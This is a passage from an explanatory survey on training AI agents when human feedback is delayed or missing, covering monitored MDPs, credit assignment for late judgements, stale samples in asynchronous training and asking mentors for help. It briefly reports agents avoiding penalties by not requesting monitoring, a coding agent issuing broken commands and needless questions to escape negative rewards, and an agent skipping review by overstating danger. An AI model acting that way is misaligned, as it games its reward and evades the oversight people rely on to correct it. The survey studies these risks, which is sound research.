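Agents also go without feedback when they aren't paused, for example after the reviewer has gone home. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this by splitting the agent's world into an environment, which produces a reward for every action, and a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees that reward. The monitor's states can be as simple as "on" and "off". *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a follow-up, gives the battery level of a device and the location of a human expert as further examples. In the server hall, the monitor's state might include who is on duty and how many requests are in the queue.

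At each step, the agent chooses an action in the environment and an action towards the monitor, such as asking to be monitored. It tries to maximise the sum of the environment's reward and the monitor's reward, which can be negative to represent the cost of monitoring. When the monitor hides the environment's reward, the agent receives a blank, written ⊥.

Missing feedback is different from a score of zero. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, it receives no feedback, but the spill is just as bad as if the owner had seen it. Waiting for the owner's verdict in the evening would not solve the problem, because the water may have dried by then.

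Parisi and colleagues tested several ways of handling unobserved rewards on a grid of nine cells. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, some cells carried a penalty of 10, and each monitored step carried a penalty of 0.2. The best policy is to learn which cells carry penalties and then stop using monitoring.

| Treatment of a blank | Agent can ask at any step | A button turns monitoring on and off |
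|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | Crosses the penalty cells unmonitored and asks only where the reward is positive | Crosses the penalty cells, turns monitoring on, then goes to the goal |
| Leave the step out of training | Asks at every step | Acts at random while monitoring is off |
| Fill it in with a learned prediction | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |

The first two treatments resemble stopping the clock and deleting data, and they produce similar biases. An agent that counts blanks as zeros can avoid a penalty by not asking about it. An agent that leaves blanks out learns only how to behave while someone is watching. The prediction in the last row depends on the environment's state and the agent's action, but not on the monitor, so a bad action is rated equally bad whether or not anyone sees it. Sampled review relies on the same independence from the monitor, which is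 one reason an agent must not be able to recognise the sampled cases.

Parisi and colleagues prove that the prediction method finds the best policy if the monitor never shows a false reward and the agent can eventually observe every reward. Learning still took up to twice as long as for an agent that saw every reward.

The second of those conditions often fails in practice. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) give the example of human supervisors who are never available in the evening. Their algorithm spends some episodes trying to observe rewards it has not yet seen. In the others, it assumes that any reward it has never seen is the worst possible, so it may pass up a good option, but it avoids disasters that nobody could have warned it about. It outperformed the best earlier method on 43 of 48 test problems and roughly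 matched it on the other five.

The number of steps on which the algorithm performs poorly has a proven limit, which is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If reviewers respond to 5% of cases instead of all of them, the limit grows 20-fold. In one of the tests, the algorithm needed about 30% fewer steps when it knew in advance how the monitor worked. Telling an agent when its reviewers are available could therefore save the reviewers some time.

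These results apply to problems small enough for the agent to count its visits to each state. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) used neural networks to train a simulated plant-watering robot in a world with more than 10^18 states. When the robot learned to predict the reward, it soon stopped asking for monitoring and watered the plants well. Counting blanks as zeros made it ask all the time, and leaving them out made it ask only when it watered a plant. The small grid showed a different pattern, so it is hard to predict whether a given shortcut will produce too many requests or too few.

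A neural network can also apply what it learned in monitored situations to ones that nobody monitors. This helps if the situations are alike, but if they differ, the network may predict a reward for something harmful. To address this, Mohammedalamen and Bowling draw N reward predictions and train the policy on its average result under the worst k of them. The robot learns to be careful where the predictions disagree, and its behavior changes little where they agree.

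In all of these experiments, a reward arrives immediately or not at all. A 30-minute review fits neither case, because the controller gets its answer late.

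## Matching late feedback to the right action and the right version of the agent

If a reviewer takes 30 minutes and answers only "good" or "bad", the server-hall controller has to identify which of its recent decisions the answer refers to. By then, training may also have changed the behaviour the reviewer judged.

### Which action the judgement concerns

Researchers first encountered this problem with delays of less than a second. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a method that lets people train game-playing agents by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. TAMER learns to predict how the person would score each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece a second, so a key press clearly concerned the last piece. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock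 back and forth to climb a steep hill, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to respond to individual actions.

TAMER therefore spreads each judgement over several recent actions. Let f be the probability distribution of the person's reaction time. An action that was in progress between t₁ and t₂ seconds before the key press gets the credit

c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from t₁ to t₂

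which is the probability that the person was reacting to that action. Suppose an agent acts every half second and reaction times are spread evenly between 0 and 2 seconds. Each of the last four actions then gets a quarter of the credit.

Knox and Stone gave no credit to anything the agent did in the 0.2 seconds before a feedback key press, because people can't react that fast. For Mountain Car, they spread the credit evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before the press. If the press comes just as a step ends, the latest action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

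Some of this credit goes to actions that the person had no opinion about. Over many key presses the errors tend to average out, because a bad action is in the window whenever the person objects to it, while the actions around it vary. The errors don't average out if the bad action always follows the same harmless one. Slowing the agent down would remove the need to guess which action the person meant, but Knox and Stone point out that even in a simulator this can change the task.

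Another method shifts the judgement back by a fixed delay. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) used this in COACH, an algorithm they tested on a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. COACH applied each score to the action six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier and gave a shrinking share to the actions before that. For ordinary scores, the share halved roughly every 0.45 seconds. The trainer could also give a special large reward whose share took nearly four minutes to halve. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to teach, so this large reward covered almost everything the robot had done.

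The right delay varies with the task and the person. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted COACH to the video game Minecraft and found that a delay of one step, just over a second, worked well. *Deep TAMER* (2017) tried spreading the credit over a window from 0.28 to 4 seconds.

Ignoring the delay can cancel the benefit of feedback. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, simulated a person who told an agent in a maze whether each move had brought it closer to the goal. The feedback arrived immediately in 30% of cases, one step late in 60% and two steps late in 10%, so an agent that treated all of it as immediate applied 70% of the judgements to the wrong move. Immediate feedback helped this agent, but delayed feedback left it about as good as an agent that received no feedback. Arakawa and colleagues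 write that ignoring delays can make feedback harmful overall, though their maze results did not show this.

Their algorithm did better, even though it assumed all three delays were equally likely. It also learned separately from the maze's rewards, so the delay estimate can't explain all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests a rough guess about the delay is good enough for short delays like these.

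More recent work makes the guess easier by collecting scores continuously. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to rate an agent by moving a mouse pointer over a scale while they watched. This produced a score for every moment, and the researchers could assume one constant delay for everybody. Ten minutes of this feedback raised success rates by up to 30% compared with the same learning algorithm without it. A neural network trained to imitate each person's scores then took over the scoring as training continued.

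Reviews that take minutes or hours don't need any of these estimates if the software labels each request. Suppose reviews in the server hall take between 20 and 40 minutes and the answers come back unlabelled. If an answer could match any of 20 settings, spreading the credit evenly would give each one 5%. With a request number on the answer, all the credit goes to the setting the reviewer judged. But the label shows only which action the reviewer looked at, and an earlier action may have caused the problem.

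### When people step in late

Someone who takes the wheel just before a self-driving car hits a tree shows the car how to avoid the tree, but not how to stay on the road. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect of such delays by training a simulated humanoid robot on recordings of an expert program that took control when the robot made mistakes. With the same amount of data, the robot's average reward was 4,165 when the expert stepped in early, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 when the expert stepped in late.

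When people take a long time to intervene, the agent's actions just before the intervention include good ones as well as bad ones, so treating them all as bad would mislabel some. Zhu and colleagues asked people to rate afterwards how late they had stepped in, on a four-point scale from "minor mistake" to "already crashed". If a stretch of driving made a tolerant person step in, it must have been worse than one that an equally tolerant or stricter person let pass. The method uses many such comparisons to estimate how bad each action was.

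In a simple highway simulator, 34% of runs with this method ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for a standard method that only copies what the person did after taking over. An older method that assumes prompt interventions failed in every run. The gains were smaller at a simulated roundabout and an intersection. When the researchers replaced people's own ratings of their delay with the delay those people had been asked to aim for, the highway failure rate rose from 34% to 58%. Asking reviewers how late they were therefore seems worthwhile, even if they can answer only roughly.

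This delay may change as the agent improves. Zhu and colleagues expect people to wait longer as they come to trust the agent, so they increased the delay during training to imitate this. But *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) cites earlier work by the same group in which people stepped in sooner when a robot seemed more competent, and sometimes corrected it unnecessarily.

### Praise that depends on the agent's habits

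People also judge an action by what they have come to expect from the agent. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this in an online study in which participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal by a short route without crossing forbidden squares, but the dog followed a script. In its first two attempts, it behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third, it always took the same acceptable but slow route.

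People tended to score the first step of that route by whether it was better or worse than the dog's earlier behavior. On a scale from −50 to 50, the median score was 24 if the earlier behavior had been bad, −23.5 if it had been acceptable, and −18 if it had been good.

COACH allows for this by treating a score as an estimate of the action's *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is again the value of an action, and V(s) is the value of what the agent normally does in that state. Suppose weak cooling is worth 2 in some state of the server hall, moderate cooling 5 and strong cooling 8. While the controller nearly always chooses weak cooling, moderate cooling has an advantage of 5 − 2 = 3 and deserves praise. Once the controller has learned to choose strong cooling, the advantage of moderate cooling falls to 5 − 8 = −3.

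A score of 3 that arrives after this change pushes the controller back towards moderate cooling. This update is wrong, even though the score was right when the reviewer chose it and the request number links it to the right action. Trainers who use such scores directly therefore need to know which version of the agent the reviewer was watching.

TAMER has a different weakness, because it treats scores as lasting facts about an action. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once more for this, but the single reward was smaller than the total TAMER had learned to predict, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still and the robot drove off.

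COACH doesn't have this problem, because any positive score strengthens the behaviour. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can settle on worse behaviour than necessary under three plausible ways of scoring, including scores that follow the advantage. They proved that an episodic variant of the algorithm converges under all three.

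Reviewers' standards can also drift during a single session. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) re-examined the continuous scores from the 50 participants in GUIDE and found that similar behaviour often received very different scores. Ji and Chen suggest that people at first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to reach the goal. They therefore compare moments only within the same five-second window, when the person's standard has probably not changed. Each window contains ten scored moments, which make 45 pairs, and differences of less than 5% of the scale count as ties.

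Ji and Chen also combined the comparisons from all the participants. In the more complex tasks, agents trained this way did better than those trained on a detailed, expert-designed reward. But the method needs a steady stream of scores, and a reviewer in the server hall who answers twice an hour never produces two judgements within five seconds.

### Comparing clips while the agent trains

An influential asynchronous design from 2017 already relied on comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. They used a reward model, as chatbot training does now, and ran all the steps at the same time. The agent practised in a simulator while people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips and the reward model trained on all the comparisons collected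 so far.

The agent never waited for a person. It received each new version of the reward model and continued. Because its reward could change at any time, the researchers chose policy-gradient algorithms, which others had already used successfully with changing rewards.

The reward model adds up the predicted rewards in each clip, R₁ and R₂, and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first clip as

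P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the totals are 3 and 2, the probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit people's choices. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

Hired reviewers took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. The Atari agents got 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. On the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the true score, but on Qbert the agent never learned to beat the first level. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less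 than an hour. Overall, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

This design largely avoids both problems of late feedback. Each comparison is stored with the clips it concerns, so nobody has to guess the delay. It also remains useful after the agent changes, because it trains the reward model, which scores whatever the current agent does. One clip can still be better than another even if the agent no longer behaves like either.

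The reward model can become outdated, though. In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to extremely long volleys. Early clips probably contained few examples of an agent scoring well, so the reward model had little chance to learn how much that mattered. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

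The researchers attribute irregular progress on one of the robot tasks to a hired reviewer who departed from the usual feedback schedule. An agent that doesn't wait for its reviewers can still train for too long on an outdated estimate of what they want.

### Training on samples from older versions

Developers of language models now use asynchronous training on a much larger scale, often with automatic tests instead of human reviewers. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a maths problem or fixing a program, and a trainer uses the scored attempts to update the model. Producing the attempts typically takes more than 70% of training time, according to *Part II* (2025), a report on a training system called ROLL Flash. If the trainer waits for every attempt in a batch to finish, a few very long ones leave expensive hardware idle.

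Asynchronous training removes this wait. The model keeps producing attempts while the trainer updates it using those already finished. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that one such system processed more than 80 million attempts in twelve production jobs. The report describes the central challenge as keeping the system fast while coping with policy staleness, changing workloads and failures.

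*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes how staleness builds up while the model works on an attempt and again while the finished attempt waits for the trainer. Human review would add a third delay. In the system that *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes, a long task can continue after a model update, so one version may start it and another finish it. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes labeling every token with the version that produced it. Without such labels, a reviewer's verdict on a whole task can't be divided among the versions that carried it out.

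A common safeguard is a limit on staleness. *DORA* (2026) states it as

v(current) − v(sample) ≤ K

where v is the version number and K is the largest gap the developer allows. Practice varies widely. The system in *Laminar* (2025) has no fixed limit, but its samples are typically less than three versions old. The SEA-LION developers train on tokens up to 32 versions old. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because 32 small updates may change a model less than two large ones.

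A limit that suits automatic tests could easily exclude human review. Suppose the trainers update the server-hall controller every ten minutes and set K to 2. A 30-minute review would arrive three versions late, so they would discard it. With K = 3, they would keep that review but discard one that took 40 minutes.

Discarding late samples also biases the samples that remain. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that time limits can favour short responses, because long ones are more likely to miss the deadline. With human reviewers, the missing judgements would often be about the cases that took longest to decide, which are probably the difficult ones where the agent most needs feedback.

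### Giving old actions the right weight

Trainers can also keep an old sample and change how much it counts. *Importance weighting* multiplies its effect by

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

which is the probability of the action under the new version divided by its probability under the old one. If the old version took an action with probability 0.5 and the new one would take it with probability 0.1, the weight is 0.2. In 100 visits to the same state, the old version took the action about 50 times, and 50 × 0.2 = 10, which is how often the new version would take it.

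In the reverse case, the weight is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. Ten samples then count as 50, and one mistaken judgement has five times the effect on training. Trainers therefore usually *clip* large weights. With a cap of 2, the ten samples count as 20. This makes training more stable but gives too little weight to actions that the new version favours. *Part II* describes methods that instead drop a token's contribution if its weight is too far from 1. Neither approach helps with an action that the old version never tried, because there is no judgement to reweight.

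The system has to record the old probability when the agent acts. Arumugam and colleagues did this in their version of COACH, which reused human feedback from earlier in the session. But a weight is never negative, so it can change how much outdated praise counts but cannot turn it into criticism. For example, the score of 3 for moderate cooling would still be praise after the controller had learned to do better.

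Language models add a further difficulty because each response contains many actions, one per token. If the new version is 1% more likely to choose each of 1,000 tokens, the weight for the whole response is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Many methods avoid such extreme weights by weighting each token separately.

*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that separate weights for each token correct for how likely the new version is to choose that token, but not for how likely it is to reach that point in the text. Suppose an old server-hall controller often let the temperature reach 28 °C, and the new one rarely does. The weights can correct for what the new controller would do at 28 °C, but the training data will still contain far too many cases at that temperature.

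Hu and colleagues show that the possible error grows with the average drift between the versions and with the square of the attempt's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error at the same average drift. Their method measures how much the probabilities of the chosen tokens have changed since the model produced them, and drops the whole attempt if the average change is too large. This limits the actual change in behaviour, whereas K only counts updates.

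With this check, a small model trained stably for 6,000 updates on samples about four versions old, and its accuracy on competition maths problems rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. A larger model trained stably for 1,450 updates on samples about eight versions old. Without the check, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates. When the researchers removed individual tokens instead of whole attempts, training collapsed near update 1,200, so a shorter test could have missed the problem. Training also collapsed in earlier runs that used a different measure of change with very strict limits, which rejected up to 99% of the data.

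These experiments used tasks that software can score, so they show how to handle a changing agent but not a slow human reviewer. Importance weighting also assumes that the judgement is still correct. It cannot adjust if engineers have replaced a fan in the server hall since the action, or if the reviewer now expects more from the controller.

### Serving, judging and training at once

Some companies now train models on feedback from their users. Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, has a model that suggests the next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company improves this model by training it on which suggestions people accept or reject. Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on real interactions because simulated users introduce errors of their own, and it produces a new version every five hours. Even if the trainers could include feedback at the last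 minute, an objection made at a random moment would therefore wait an average of two and a half hours for the next version.

Live feedback also gives the agent ways to avoid criticism. According to a summary of Cursor's account on daily.dev, a site for programmers, Composer learned to issue broken commands to escape negative rewards and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. The unnecessary questions may be hard to spot because they can look like caution to a reviewer.

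The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) directly measures the correction delay in a system that learns from a stream of user actions. The median time from an action to the release of a model trained on it is 45 minutes, and the 99th percentile is 60 minutes. A new version enters service every ten minutes, so about four others usually enter service and are replaced before the user's action has any effect. The system does not wait for human review, so the whole delay comes from processing and training.

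*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for personal assistants that completely separates answering, judging and training. The assistant answers the next request while a second model judges its previous answer and a trainer updates the assistant. Users never wait for training, and updates take effect only at set points, so the assistant doesn't change versions halfway through an answer.

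The second model bases its judgements on what happens next. If the user asks the same thing again, it treats this as a sign of dissatisfaction. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", it also turns the remark into a hint about what the assistant should have done. In simulations of people in different professions, the assistant adapted to a user's preferences within about ten sessions.

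Every request carries a label for its conversation, so feedback from one user doesn't end up in another user's session. But within a conversation, the system treats each message as a reaction to the answer just before it. If a user notices a mistake only three answers later, the complaint counts against the wrong answer. This is the problem TAMER originally addressed, but here there is no reliable distribution of reaction times, because people can take seconds or days to discover an error.

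Another option is to leave the model unchanged. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that turn feedback on each episode into short notes and look them up when a similar task arrives. A single verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" after each episode raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent that could only search the policy documents. Adding corrections raised it to 2.6 times the same baseline.

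A stored note can affect the next episode, so the correction delay is hardly longer than the review delay. Importance weights are also unnecessary, because training doesn't reuse old actions. But the agent's behaviour still changes as notes accumulate, and a note can go out of date, just as an approval can. In the server hall, a note to use stronger cooling in the afternoon may be good advice until someone installs a better fan.

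## Choosing what to do while an answer is pending

An agent that asks a question without stopping needs an *interim policy*, a rule for how to behave until the answer arrives. It could stand still, for example, or follow its old plan as if it had not asked. In the server hall, switching to full cooling at 27 °C worked well for a review of exactly 30 minutes, but an agent rarely knows how long it will wait. Often the agent must also choose which question to ask, and that choice and the choice of interim policy affect each other.

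### The value of a question

Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2012), in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, study a robot whose operator is often busy with other tasks. "Transient policy" is their name for the interim policy. Their model has two parts:

- **The world.** The robot knows how its actions change the state, but not which of several reward functions describes what the operator wants.
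- **The robot's knowledge.** This is a list of probabilities, one for each candidate reward function. It stays the same until an answer arrives and then changes to fit the answer. The waiting time τ is random, but the robot knows how likely each length is.

The robot's choice of question and its choice of what to do while waiting are linked in planning, even though asking does not change the world and the robot's actions do not affect the operator's answer or its timing. The best question depends on the robot's state when the answer arrives, and the best behaviour in the meantime depends on what the answer might be.

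The value of asking question q and following interim policy π until the answer arrives has three terms:

V(q, π) = c(q) + E[reward earned while waiting] + E[γ^τ · V*(s_τ, ψ_τ)]

The first term is the penalty for asking, which is zero or negative. In the third term, s_τ is the state when the answer arrives, ψ_τ is the robot's knowledge once it has the answer, and V* is the best expected return from then on. E averages over waiting times, answers and events in the world.

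The robot calculates V* as if it will ask nothing more, although it can repeat the calculation after each answer. For any question, finding the best interim policy is then an ordinary planning problem with a final payoff that depends on where the robot is when the answer arrives. The robot solves this problem for every possible question and picks the best pair of question and policy.

### Two jobs and one question

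Suppose an agent has two jobs, A and B. Each takes one step, gives a reward of 1 if the agent does it right, and cannot be undone. The agent is 90% sure how to do A and 50% sure how to do B. It loses 0.2 for every step until it finishes. Asking carries no penalty, but an answer takes three steps to arrive.

| Behaviour | Reward while waiting | Value when the answer arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
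| Do both jobs without asking | – | – | 1.0 |
| Ask about B and stand idle | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Ask about B and do A meanwhile | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Ask about A and do B meanwhile | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If the agent doesn't ask about B, its expected return is 0.9 + 0.5 from the two jobs minus 0.4 for the two steps, or 1.0. If it asks and stands idle, it loses 0.6 during the wait and then gains 0.9 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.5 from the two jobs, for a total of 0.9. If it asks and does A during the wait, it gains 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in that time and then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 from B, for a total of 1.1.

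The same question is therefore worth asking under one interim policy but not the other. Doing useful work during the wait also raises the longest delay at which asking is worthwhile from two steps to three. The last row shows the result when the question and the behaviour are mismatched, so that the agent asks about the job it already understands and guesses at the one it doesn't.

An interim policy can also include a time to stop waiting. Suppose the answer about B takes either one step or five, with equal probability. The average wait is still three steps, so an agent that does A and then waits however long it takes still expects 1.1. But if no answer has come after one step, the agent knows that it must wait four more. Guessing at B is now worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while waiting is worth 1 − 1.0 = 0. An agent that stops waiting then gets 1.5 half the time and 1.0 otherwise, or 1.25 on average.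 It never expects to do worse than if it hadn't asked. This depends on a wrong guess about B being tolerable, which it often isn't for the actions that people most want to review.

### The machine-configuration experiment

Cohn and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent that assembles a machine from three components, each available in three types. Selecting a component and assigning its type are separate steps, so the job takes at least six steps. The agent cannot change an assignment later, and it loses 0.2 for every step until the machine is finished. It starts with ten equally likely sets of user preferences. It asks the user one question at the start and gets the answer two steps later, except in the version of the test where it never asks.

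The researchers ran 180 trials, each with different possible preferences. From best to worst, the main methods ranked as follows:

1. Plan the question and the interim policy together.
2. Keep to the plan the agent would have followed without asking, and choose the best question for that plan.
3. Never ask.
4. Always wait for the answer, and choose the best question for that.

The joint planner was certain to rank first because it computes the best possible behaviour for this setting. The last-place result surprised the researchers. Two extra steps of delay lost the agent more than the best answer could gain it. The second method assembled the components in a fixed order, so the answer to its most useful question would sometimes have arrived after it had assigned the component concerned. In those cases it asked a less useful question. The joint planner asked about components it was unsure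 of and assigned the others while it waited.

This doesn't show that waiting is usually a mistake. With higher stakes or a lower penalty per step, waiting could be better than guessing, and Cohn and colleagues say that an agent might justifiably wait if it is unsure enough about every component. The simulated user also answered truthfully and on time in every case. Nothing in the simulation changed unless the agent acted, so waiting lost only time, whereas in a live environment the state can also get worse while the agent waits.

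The full calculation becomes slow when there are many possible questions and answers. A fifth method, which grouped similar answers, did nearly as well as the joint planner while using about 30% of the computation.

### Work that does not need the answer

Job A could go ahead because it didn't depend on the answer about B. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, build a model around this kind of work. In their example, an agent is buying something for a manager and doesn't know the longest delivery time the manager would accept. It can ask the manager, who is only sometimes available, or search earlier orders for the answer. Or it can work out the total cost of each offer, which it will have to do anyway.

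Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask early. An agent with nothing else to do may as well search the records first, since a successful search spares the manager an interruption. But if the agent still has costs to work out, searching delays that work, whereas the agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. In one numerical example, the records contain the answer half the time and the manager is available half the time. Adding one step of other work makes it best to ask immediately, which raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses its reviewer.

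The agent can also keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. For an agent with no other work left, another search is worthwhile while the manager is away if

q · (η + w/a) > c

Here q is the chance that the search succeeds, η is the cost of the manager's time for one answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, a is the chance that the manager is available in any period, and c is the cost of the search. The average wait is 1/a periods, so a successful search saves w/a in delay. With η = w = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the agent should keep searching as long as its chance of success is above 3.3%. If the manager is available only a tenth of the time, even a 1% chance is enough.

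Some systems don't allow this overlap. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test of how well coding agents clarify a client's requirements, the agent can inspect files while it asks questions but cannot write the software until it has finished asking. This guarantees that the answers come before any work that depends on them. An agent that works while it waits has to decide which parts don't depend on the answer, and it may be wrong. Wang and colleagues' model avoids this problem by fixing the independent work in advance.

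### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

The models so far add up rewards and penalties, so good results elsewhere can make up for a bad guess. Adding them up is wrong if a single error is irreparable. A controller with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step has a low average risk per step, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all 1,000 steps of a run is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

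Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the chances at each step instead of adding them:

chance of no catastrophe = μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

Here μ_t is the chance of getting through step t safely if nothing has gone wrong before. The agent never sees these chances. It learns only by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent aims for its total risk to approach the mentor's, and for the share of steps on which it asks to fall to zero, as T grows.

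Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent either asks its mentor for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. They also show that an agent can avoid both outcomes under two further assumptions. The first is that the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a known family of rules, and that this family is simple enough to be learnable if mistakes were harmless. The second is that advice carries over between similar situations. If the mentor recommended an action in situation x′, taking it in situation x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number.

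In the algorithm, an ordinary learning method proposes an action. If the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor says. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to earning reward in a world that nobody resets, where some states can never be reached again.

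The agent may still ask a very large number of questions. If n numbers describe a situation, the proven limit on questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, the limit over a million steps is about 32,000 questions for n = 1 and 530,000 for n = 10. The agent also needs a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar situations, which the 2025 paper describes as a major open problem.

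### Where the guarantee needs an immediate answer

At each step of this model, the agent sees the situation, decides whether to ask, sees the mentor's choice, and only then acts. The 2025 paper also uses models in which catastrophe is impossible, and in those models the answer can come after the action. In both of its models with irreparable errors, the answer comes before the action, so the guarantee relies on the pause assumption in the cases where safety is at stake.

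If the mentor takes 30 steps to answer, the agent has to act 30 times without advice, starting in a situation it has just found too unfamiliar to handle alone. If each action has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it for the whole wait is 0.99^30, or about 74%. The agent may also meet other unfamiliar situations before the answer arrives.

The similarity assumption does help with advice that arrives late. If the situation has moved a distance D during the wait, following the old advice once lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × D, compared with the mentor's choice for the new situation. So a stale approval is tolerable if the world has moved only a little. But this bound covers only the step when the agent uses the advice, not the steps before it.

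The "Heaven or Hell" problem in the 2025 paper shows how much a short delay can matter. The agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, without knowing which is which. A mentor who answers immediately solves the problem. If the mentor answers one step later and the agent cannot stand still, the agent has to guess and learns only afterward whether it guessed right.

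Standing still would restore the guarantee if the agent could do so safely for any length of time and the situation stayed the same, because the agent would then act in the situation it had asked about. An exploring robot in an empty building may be able to wait like this, but a self-driving car on a motorway cannot. The same paper acknowledges that a mentor may not always be available.

### When the danger is already approaching

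Plaut and colleagues mostly worry about an agent that causes a catastrophe by acting. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, also considers catastrophes that happen if nobody acts in time.

Kosoy's forum post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* uses a more familiar setting, in which an agent can hand individual decisions to an advisor. The advisor must avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of choosing a nearly optimal one. Under these conditions, the agent learns to perform almost as well as possible. Kosoy calls the requirement unrealistic for people, and unsuitable for using AI against an approaching catastrophe, because it assumes the advisor can already avoid any catastrophe alone.

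In a later version of the model, Kosoy divides the trustworthy states into safe and dangerous ones. In a dangerous state, a catastrophe can happen at any step until someone removes the danger, so every delay lowers the expected value. The advisor may hesitate or wander there, as long as they have some chance of taking the right step and almost never make the danger worse. Kosoy proves that the agent can still come close to the best possible result, even when the advisor alone would almost certainly fail.

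Her example is like a lock that ends the danger when someone enters the right code. The advisor recognises the code but types and deletes digits at random, while the agent has a short list of candidates. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the code has 20 binary digits, the list has ten codes, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 per step. The advisor alone would need roughly a million steps and would almost certainly be too late. The agent can enter each code, ask the advisor whether to confirm it, and delete it if the answer is no. This takes at most about 400 steps, with a 4% risk of catastrophe.

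That calculation again assumes immediate answers, as Kosoy's model does. If the advisor took 1,000 steps to answer each of ten questions, the whole process would take about 10,400 steps and the risk would rise to 65%. The agent would then do better to ask about all ten codes at once.

The two settings call for opposite behaviour during a wait. If the current state is safe and the danger lies in acting, the agent should hold still. If the danger is already approaching, holding still may be the worst option. Let δ be the chance of catastrophe per step while the agent waits, and m the number of steps until the answer. Waiting carries a risk of

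1 − (1 − δ)^m

If δ is 1% a minute, waiting 30 minutes for a review carries a 26% risk of catastrophe. If the answer would remove all further danger, the agent should wait only when acting on its own best guess is more than 26% likely to end in catastrophe.

A serious objection to letting an agent make this comparison itself is that both numbers are its own estimates. An agent that exaggerates the approaching danger, or its own competence, can justify skipping the review. This can happen without dishonesty. If training rewards fast results, it can also reward overestimating the danger of delay. It is safer for people to decide in advance what counts as an emergency and what the agent may then do. The rule that turns the cooling to full at a set temperature works this way, since the controller does not decide whether it applies.

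### Reversible actions first

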